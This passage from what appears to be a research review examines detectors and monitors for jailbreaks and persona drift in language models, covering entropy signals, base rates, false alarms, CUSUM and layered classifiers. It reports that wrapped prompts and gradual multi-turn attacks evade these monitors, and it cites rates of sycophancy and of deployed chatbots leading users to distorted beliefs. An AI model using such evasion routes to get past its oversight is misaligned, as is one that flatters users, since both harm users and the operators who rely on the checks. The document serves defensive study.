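The sets of prompts may also differ in ways unrelated to harm. In the first layer the researchers probed in Llama, where the network has done little or no processing of context, the highest entropy in the prompt already had an AUROC of 0.93. Differences in vocabulary could explain this, as could differences in length, because longer prompts have more chances to contain an extreme value. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy, and leave comparisons with simple detectors based on length or topic to future work.

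The results on benign look-alikes, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste," support this concern. On Llama and Qwen, a harmful prompt scored higher than a look-alike in only about 35 percent of pairs, which is worse than chance. These are the prompts where an operator would most need the detector. The researchers conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed more than whether it is harmful.

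The main limitation for persona drift is that the trajectory covers the tokens of one prompt, not the turns of a conversation. Falling entropy between the first and last words of a message doesn't show whether the model is more likely to misbehave at turn 12 than at turn 5. Nikolenko and colleagues also did not check whether the models complied with the prompts. The versions of Llama and Gemma they used had no assistant training, so the signal in those models can't reflect a trained habit of refusing.

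Other work also finds useful signals away from the output. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied hidden states from a harmful question into the model's processing of a similar harmless one, then checked whether the model refused the harmless question. Across 40 pairs of questions, copying worked best with middle-layer states from just after the harmful word, and less well with states from the end of the prompt. Their detector, which uses hidden states rather than entropy, caught over 85 percent of attacks of one type and over 97 percent of another, at a threshold that flagged 10 percent of benign look-alikes.

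*Before the Last Token* reports that probes reading only the last token of a prompt detect plain harmful requests but miss many jailbreaks. Hoffend (2025) describes a signal in Llama 3.1 70B that peaks in the middle layers and then drops, but warns that the unusual structure of jailbreak prompts could produce this pattern even if the model doesn't recognize harm.

### Recognising harm does not predict success

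Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested whether a good detector of harmful prompts also identifies the attacks that succeed. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests and gave each to Llama 3.1 8B in two versions, one plain and one wrapped in the kind of text that jailbreaks use. A safety classifier judged whether each reply was harmful. The detector computed its score from the model's attention patterns and had been trained to separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

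| Result | Plain requests | Wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful reply | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC, harmful against benign prompts | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC, successful against failed attacks | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The detector recognised harmful prompts well but ranked the successful attacks below the failed ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that wrapping a request may weaken the internal features that indicate harm and separately make the model more likely to comply. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiment does not identify the cause.

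The reversal would matter in practice. A filter set to flag about 6 percent of benign prompts would have blocked 31 of the 73 wrapped requests that failed, but only 4 of the 27 that succeeded. It would have prevented some harm, but most of the wrapped requests it blocked would have failed without it.

A measure of the model's tendency to refuse, computed from its output scores, showed the same reversal. On another set of 350 attacks, perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, had an AUROC of 0.487 for predicting success. The entropy of the reply could still be a better signal, since neither measure captures it. But these results show that a measure with a high AUROC for detecting harmful prompts may be useless for predicting whether an attack will succeed.

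When the researchers trained a detector on attack outcomes, using the same internal features, it separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.930. The figure was 0.875 for a type of wrapping absent from its training data and 0.725 on the separate set of 350 attacks. The reversal did not hold on Mistral, where the original kind of score was close to chance. The main result is also based on only 27 successes, and a second judge model classified only 14 of them as harmful.

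The next table sorts the single-prompt studies by what their comparisons can show.

| Study | Groups compared | Target tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Jailbreak and benign prompts | Harmful prompt |
| Yigit and colleagues | Harmful and benign prompts | Harmful prompt |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Harmful and benign prompts | Harmful prompt |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacks and benign look-alikes | Harmful prompt |
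| Candogan and colleagues | Successful attacks and benign prompts | Harmful prompt and compliance, not separated |
| Rubenbauer and colleagues | Answered jailbreaks and all other prompts | Mostly harmful prompt, some evidence on compliance |
| Luo and colleagues | Successful and failed attacks | Compliance now |

### Compliance and refusal can both look certain

Even a perfect measurement of uncertainty would not distinguish a model that is sure to comply from one that is sure to refuse. Suppose an operator samples many replies to the same prompt and sorts them into compliance and refusal. The decision-space entropy is 0.14 bits whether the model complies 2 percent or 98 percent of the time. High entropy therefore identifies attacks that work intermittently but misses those that almost always work.

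Token-level entropy has a similar problem because refusals and compliant replies can both start with a stock phrase. As with the faulty agent Paul, the operator also needs to know whether the model refused or complied in the sampled replies. This requires generating at least the start of a harmful reply and having software judge it, so checking the reply directly may be simpler than measuring uncertainty.

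A model's certainty about one prompt is also weak evidence of how it will respond to similar prompts. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, collected about 10,000 harmless requests and paraphrases, and found cases where a model accepted one wording but refused another with nearly the same meaning. A model could be almost certain to refuse the original request and still comply after a small change. Sampling replies to several paraphrases might reveal this instability, though it would take several times as much computation.

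*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that models that comply with a jailbreak still have a hidden signal that their output is harmful as they write it. Its method brings out this signal by adding the phrase "Note that this is" to the partial reply. This could help an operator stop a harmful reply partway through, even if the model is confident about every next word, but it would not warn the operator before the reply begins.

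### Forecasting compliance at a later turn

Gradual attacks are hard to forecast because each message can be an ordinary next step from the one before. If a model is 99 percent likely to comply with an early request and 97 percent likely to comply with the last one, its decision-space entropy rises only from 0.08 to 0.19 bits. Its uncertainty stays low at every turn, even though its replies have become harmful.

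Hidden states can also fail to reveal the change. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that a model can represent the harmful final reply in a gradual jailbreak as benign, although probes on its hidden states classified single-turn examples with over 99 percent accuracy. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector must use the dialogue history, because judging one prompt at a time misses intent spread over several turns.

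*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a forecast. Before each reply, its monitor converts the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B into a compact description of how safe the conversation is. A small network predicts how this description would change over the next three turns if the user continued an attack, and if the user behaved normally. A large difference between the two predictions suggests that the model is vulnerable. The monitor combines these predictions with the risk accumulated over earlier turns.

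On three sets of conversations, the alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply. A lead of one turn gives software time to block the next reply. The monitor also flagged 6.6 to 8 percent of benign conversations. Five existing classifiers, which judged each turn separately, raised their alarms after the harmful reply on average. Without the simulated futures, the monitor's lead time on the main dataset fell from 1.11 turns to 0.53.

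Yan and colleagues controlled for topic by having GPT-4o write a benign conversation on the same subject as each attack. The two groups could still differ in writing style, because other systems wrote the attacks. The researchers also compared attacks with benign conversations, not with attacks that the model resisted. An early alarm may therefore mean that the monitor detects what the user is trying to do, not that it predicts the model's response. The monitor also reads hidden states, so output entropy might not give the same warning.

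Many attacks leave no time for a forecast. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with models from three companies, and four ended in a jailbreak. In three of these, the model complied in its first reply, and in the fourth it refused once before complying in its second reply.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) computed the average log-likelihood of each message in 103,981 conversations, using probabilities from a small outside model, Gemma 3 1B. These values measure how predictable the text was to Gemma, not how uncertain the replying model was when it wrote its responses. The analysis also focuses on the users' messages.

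An operator could look for an earlier change by using a harmful request as the fixed test question after each turn. If the model's chance of refusing fell from 99 to 70 percent while its live replies were still acceptable, the entropy of its decision would rise from 0.08 to 0.88 bits. Lu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with assigned roles, but used activations instead of entropy. The choice of request would matter, because a user who gradually weakens a model's refusals on one subject may not affect its refusals on another.

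## How often would an alarm be wrong, and what would it cost?

At realistic base rates of drift, nearly all the alarms from a fairly accurate monitor would be false. The monitor could still be useful, because some responses to an alarm have such small downsides that they are worthwhile even if only one alarm in a hundred is right. One is a silent reminder of the persona, though an operator could also send those on a fixed schedule without any alarm. No known study has measured how often an entropy monitor for persona drift would be wrong, so the calculations below use made-up detectors and results from detectors built for other problems.

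### Why rare events produce false alarms

Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 conversations, and 1 percent of them break down. The monitor catches 80 percent of the breakdowns and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other conversations. It raises 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only 7.5 percent of its alarms are right. If only 0.1 percent of conversations break down, it raises 8 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and fewer than 1 percent are right.

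Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general formula in a study of tools that predict which defendants will commit violence if released before trial. Let π be the base rate. The likelihood ratio, LR, is the share of breakdowns the monitor flags divided by the share of other conversations it flags, which is 80/10 = 8 in this example. Then

share of alarms that are right = 1 / (1 + (1 − π) / (π × LR)).

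For half the alarms to be right, the likelihood ratio LR must equal (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate of breakdowns. That ratio is 99 at a base rate of 1 percent and 999 at 0.1 percent. A monitor that catches 80 percent of breakdowns could then flag at most 0.8 percent of healthy conversations in the first case and 0.08 percent in the second.

Better calibration doesn't solve this problem. An operator could convert entropy values into accurate probabilities of breakdown, but Pollanen shows that rescaling scores leaves the conversations in the same order, so the same ones get flagged. To raise LR, the operator needs either new information or a stricter threshold, and a stricter threshold misses more breakdowns.

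### What rates have companies reported?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show possible signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The shares of messages are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03 percent, respectively.

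*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk of leading a user to distorted beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted values in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

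Other problems are far more common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8 percent of queries are malicious when it tests safety monitors.

The table applies the monitor from the first example, with an LR of 8, to several of these rates.

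| Event | Base rate | Alarms that are right | LR needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in relationship guidance | 25% | 73% | 3 |
| Sycophancy in all personal guidance | 9% | 44% | 10 |
| Malicious queries | 8% | 41% | 12 |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.08% | 0.6% | 1,300 |
| Severe potential for distorted actions | 0.02% | 0.1% | 6,000 |
| Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.08% | 10,000 |

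The base rate of persona breakdown remains unknown, and none of these figures measures it. OpenAI's figures count users in distress, and ChatGPT may answer most of them well. The figure for severe potential for distorted beliefs comes closer because it concerns what the model does, such as confirming a user's self-diagnosis without caveats. But a model can do that in its first reply, without any drift, and sycophancy may also be present from the start.

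A small percentage can still be many people. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If that figure is right, 0.07 percent of them is 560,000 people.

An operator could raise the share of correct alarms by monitoring only the conversations most at risk. Anthropic found disempowerment potential in about 9.5 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in almost none about software development. But base rates also change when a company releases a new model. In an Anthropic stress test of relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. If the rate in ordinary relationship conversations also fell by half, from 25 to 12.5 percent, the share of correct alarms from the same monitor would drop from 73 to 53 percent.

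### Why test results look better

Researchers often test detectors on sets in which about half the cases are positive. On such a set, 89 percent of the alarms in the first example would be right. The monitor would be the same, but breakdowns would be 50 times as common as at a base rate of 1 percent.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures the effect for detectors of attacks that take control of an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2 percent of cases, only 7.6 percent of its alarms were right. That fell to 0.4 percent when attacks made up 0.1 percent of cases.

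The choice of harmless cases mattered about as much. When attacks made up 2 percent of cases, 11.7 percent of alarms were right if the harmless cases were all ordinary, but 3.9 percent were right if they were all difficult. For a persona monitor, a difficult case might be a user who asks a tutor to act out a scene from a play. Testing the monitor only on homework questions would overstate how often its alarms are right.

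Thresholds chosen on curated test data can also fail on prompts from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activity. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of the harmless prompts in a curated set of instructions. At that threshold, one detector flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of prompts from real users, depending on the model it was protecting.

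When the researchers reset the thresholds using real prompts and allowed a false alarm rate of only 1 percent, none of the internal detectors caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks on average, although average AUROCs reached 0.962. Detection could also depend heavily on the exact threshold. On Llama 2, one detector caught 11 percent of one type of attack when it flagged 5.4 percent of harmless prompts, and 100 percent when it flagged 7.6 percent.

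Even the best of these detectors would raise mostly false alarms for a rare event. A detector that catches 41.6 percent of cases and flags 1 percent of the rest has an LR of about 42. At a base rate of 1 in 1,300, about 3 percent of its alarms would be right. Yan and colleagues' forecast of multi-turn jailbreaks flagged at least 6.6 percent of benign conversations. Even if it caught every breakdown, at most about 1.2 percent of its alarms would be right at that base rate.

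Confirming that false alarms are rare enough also takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 3,000 independent healthy conversations, the operator can be 95 percent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent. With only 200 such conversations, that upper limit rises to 1.5 percent.

### False alarms over many turns

A monitor that checks every turn has many chances to be wrong. If q is the chance of a false alarm at one turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation of T turns is

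1 − (1 − q)ᵀ.

If the false alarm rate per turn, q, is 1 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 turns is about 40 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the operator must reduce q to about 0.1 percent.

The stricter threshold also misses more breakdowns. Suppose healthy readings follow a normal distribution, and a breakdown raises the average by two standard deviations. A threshold that flags 1 percent of healthy readings would then catch 37 percent of readings taken during a breakdown, while one that flags 0.1 percent would catch only 14 percent.

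Turns are rarely independent, since a user who asks for a poem at turn 10 may still be discussing it at turn 12. If false alarms always came in runs of five turns, 50 turns would be equivalent to 10 independent ones, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 10 percent instead of 40. So the formula for independent turns usually overestimates how many healthy conversations get an alarm.

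But the same users would also get false alarms repeatedly. Suppose 90 percent of conversations have a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent per turn, and the other 10 percent, which involve creative writing, have a rate of 8.2 percent. The average is still 1 percent per turn. Over 50 turns, 18 percent of all conversations would get at least one false alarm, including almost 99 percent of the creative ones.

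### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A monitor can use several slightly unusual readings together, instead of waiting for one extreme value. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. At each turn it computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), where ℓₜ = log(f₁(uₜ) / f₀(uₜ)).

Here uₜ is the uncertainty at turn t, f₀ describes how likely each value is in a healthy conversation, and f₁ describes how likely it is once trouble has begun. S starts at 0. It rises when a reading is more likely during trouble than in a healthy conversation and falls when the reading is less likely, but never below 0. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h.

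For example, suppose uncertainty averages 0.3 bits in healthy conversations and 0.5 bits during trouble, with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits and a normal distribution in both cases. The formula for ℓₜ then simplifies to 5(uₜ − 0.4). The table uses made-up readings.

| Turn | Uncertainty (bits) | ℓ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
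| 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

With h = 3, the alarm sounds at turn 7, even though no single reading is more than two standard deviations above the healthy average. This threshold would cause a false alarm about once every 120 healthy turns. Raising h to 5 would reduce false alarms to about one every 930 turns, which roughly meets the 5 percent limit for a 50-turn conversation. But the alarm would then sound an average of about 10 turns after uncertainty began to rise, so it would give early warning only if the persona did not drift until after that. In the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, some models had already changed after one to five steps.

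Lorden's theorem compares rules that have the same average time between false alarms. As that time grows, CUSUM's worst-case average delay approaches the shortest that any such rule can achieve. The theorem assumes that the readings are independent and that the operator knows f₀ and f₁. If neighbouring turns are correlated, CUSUM counts much of the same evidence twice and raises more false alarms.

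The guarantee also requires ℓ to be negative on average in healthy conversations and positive on average once drift begins. If a vampire character gradually reverts to the default assistant and its entropy falls, a CUSUM set up to detect rises in entropy will stay near zero. The operator could run a second CUSUM to detect falls, but this would produce more false alarms.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a CUSUM monitor that used harmfulness scores rather than entropy. The monitor flagged 15 percent of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. It flagged only 12 percent of successful multi-turn jailbreaks, because the method requires scores to trend upward during an attack, and they did not.

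### When is it worth acting?

An operator can act on an alarm that is probably false if a needless intervention is cheap enough. Let p be the probability that the conversation will break down, B the benefit of an intervention that was needed, and C the cost of a needless one. Intervening gains pB on average and costs (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C).

The table applies this rule to four responses. Its values are invented, with a needless reminder doing 1 unit of harm and a breakdown doing 1,000.

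| Response | Harm prevented | B | C | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent persona reminder | 30% | 300 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Context reset | 50% | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Human review | 70% | 700 | 50 | 7% |
| Ending the chat | 90% | 900 | 300 | 25% |

In the first example, where the base rate was 1 percent, an alarm meant a 7.5 percent chance of breakdown. That chance would justify a reminder or a reset, and just about justify human review, but not ending the chat. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, an alarm would justify only a reminder. At 0.01 percent, it would justify none of these responses.

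The benefit also depends on how early the alarm comes. If it comes after a user has accepted a false belief, reminding the model may prevent little further harm. If B falls from 300 to 30, the threshold for a reminder rises from 0.3 to 3 percent.

A silent reminder takes little computation, and the user never sees it, but it can still change the conversation. The reminder in the coding sessions told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences. If a false alarm triggered that reminder while a model was playing a poet, it could spoil a conversation that was going well.

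A reset is more disruptive. Each one in *ERGO* requires two extra runs of the model, and badly timed or excessive rewriting can lose details. The paper also acknowledges that the model's own replies, which a reset discards, may contain important context in open-ended dialogue. A user who has spent an hour developing a story with the model could lose the parts the model wrote.

Human review takes time and exposes private conversations. On a service with a million conversations a day, a monitor that flags 10 percent of healthy ones would send about 100,000 to reviewers. At five minutes each, that is more than 8,000 hours of work every day. An operator would have to make the threshold far stricter or use software to check the alarms first.

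Ending the chat is the hardest response to justify. A false alarm would interrupt someone's work or a conversation they value. Even when the alarm is right, ending the chat could leave a suicidal user with no one to talk to, so B might be small or even negative. Moving the user to a fresh copy of the model, or to a person, may be better.

### Would a fixed schedule do as well?

An alarm is useful only if it changes what the operator does. In the first example, with a base rate of 1 percent, conversations without an alarm have a 0.22 percent chance of breaking down. This is below the 0.33 percent threshold for a reminder, so it makes sense to remind the model only after an alarm. But if a needless reminder did half as much harm, the threshold would be 0.17 percent. The operator should then send reminders in every conversation and would not need the alarm.

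The experiment by Leins and colleagues on simulated students with ADHD is the most direct comparison of scheduled and triggered reminders. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over the conversation. The fixed schedule corrected the model three times, while the triggered version corrected it whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value.

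The trigger did not lead to fewer corrections than the fixed schedule. With the trigger, the median was four corrections when the software repeated the full persona description and five when it sent a two-sentence reminder. The short reminder slowed drift by 22 percent on the fixed schedule and 27 percent with the trigger. The trigger did better at two of the seven measurements but had no significant advantage overall.

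Leins and colleagues point out that the trigger could fire only after drift had begun. An entropy alarm that fired before drift would avoid this delay. Nearly every conversation in the experiment also needed correction, because the researchers chose personas known to drift. A trigger is more useful when most conversations don't drift and scheduled reminders would mostly be unnecessary.

The corrections seem to have worn off quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points on average from one measurement to the next if there was no correction in between, and changed by less than 1 point if there was. This comparison is rough because the intervals without a correction include the initial decline. The software also showed each correction to the model for only one reply, so the effect of a reminder that stays in the context might last longer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the coding sessions,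 the effect of one reminder lasted at least 20 turns.

Another model generated the instructions that reduced the rate of drift by 87 percent. It compared each symptom with its original level and took the current situation into account. For example, it could generate an instruction for the student to act more restless. Entropy alone could not produce such an instruction, because it doesn't identify which behaviour has changed. An entropy alarm would need a second model to read the conversation.

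The 87 percent figure may be too optimistic. Leins and colleagues used the same symptom ratings to guide the corrections and to measure their success, so the model may have learned to satisfy the questionnaire rather than to play the student better. They also tested these instructions only with the trigger, so the instructions might work as well on a schedule. They did not measure how much computing the corrections required or whether the corrections made the conversation less natural, and both would affect C.

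For silent reminders, a fixed schedule is a strong alternative to an alarm, and any entropy monitor should have to outperform it. But operators can't reset, review or end every conversation on a schedule, so for those responses they still need a way to choose among conversations.

### Computing cost and second checks

Measuring token-level entropy adds almost no computation to a reply, whereas semantic entropy requires repeated sampling. If an operator asks a test question after each of 50 turns and samples ten answers each time, this adds 500 short replies per conversation. If 0.1 percent of conversations break down and the monitor catches 80 percent of them, it would have to process 1,250 conversations on average to catch one breakdown, which takes 625,000 extra replies. By comparison, adding a 78-token reminder every eight turns would insert fewer than 500 tokens into each conversation.

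A less wasteful design uses a weak monitor to select conversations for a second, closer check. Suppose that check confirms 90 percent of correct alarms and only 2 percent of false ones. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the monitor raises 8 correct and 999 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, and the second check reduces these to about 7 correct and 20 false. About a quarter of the final alarms are correct, up from less than 1 percent.

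Anthropic uses this design to block jailbreaks that seek help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In one version, about 10 percent of traffic went to the larger classifier. The final version uses a probe of the model's internal activity as the first stage. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier system. It also needed less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that checked every exchange.

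Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar saving. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made better predictions than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Both systems detect misuse rather than persona drift, and neither uses entropy. But the first stage may be the most realistic role for an entropy monitor, because many false alarms are acceptable there.

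A second check cannot catch breakdowns that the first monitor missed. It also helps less if both stages make the same errors. For example, if entropy rises because a user is writing surreal fiction, the second check adds little if its model misclassifies the fiction as a broken persona.

### Users whose conversations look uncertain

Some users would get more false alarms than others. Suppose uncertainty averages 0.3 bits in ordinary healthy conversations and 0.45 bits in healthy creative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits in both. A threshold that flags 1 percent of the ordinary readings would flag about 20 percent of the creative ones.

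Pollanen describes the same problem in the assessment of defendants. If police record more risk factors for innocent people in one group, alarms about that group are less reliable, even if its members are no more likely to offend. In the example above, suppose that 1 percent of conversations in each group break down, and that the monitor reads each conversation once and catches 80 percent of breakdowns. About 45 percent of alarms would be correct for ordinary conversations and 4 percent for creative ones.

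Comparing each conversation with its own opening turns would reduce the difference. But a user may change the subject partway through, for example by asking for a short story after working on a spreadsheet, or by mentioning a bereavement while planning a trip. An ambiguous question can also raise entropy because the model can reasonably interpret it in several ways. A persona reminder is the wrong response in that case, since the model only needs to ask what the user meant.

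Turning the monitor off for creative or emotional conversations would disable it in some of the conversations where it is most needed. Models drifted most in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, and Anthropic found the most disempowerment potential in conversations about relationships. Raising an alarm for every distressed user would not work well either. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations, more than four times the rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs. Even if every conversation with that potential involved a severely vulnerable user, at least three-quarters of the alarms for such users would be false.

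An operator can measure the harm from a needless intervention. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT short notes about safety concerns from a user's earlier conversations, it tested whether the notes made everyday chats worse and found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred. An operator could test persona reminders the same way, but would need to report results for creative and emotional conversations separately, because an average over all chats could hide harm to a small group.

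User ratings are a poor measure of how much a needed intervention helps. Anthropic found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had drafted, but stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs. Someone in Allan Brooks's position might therefore have rated a timely correction poorly.
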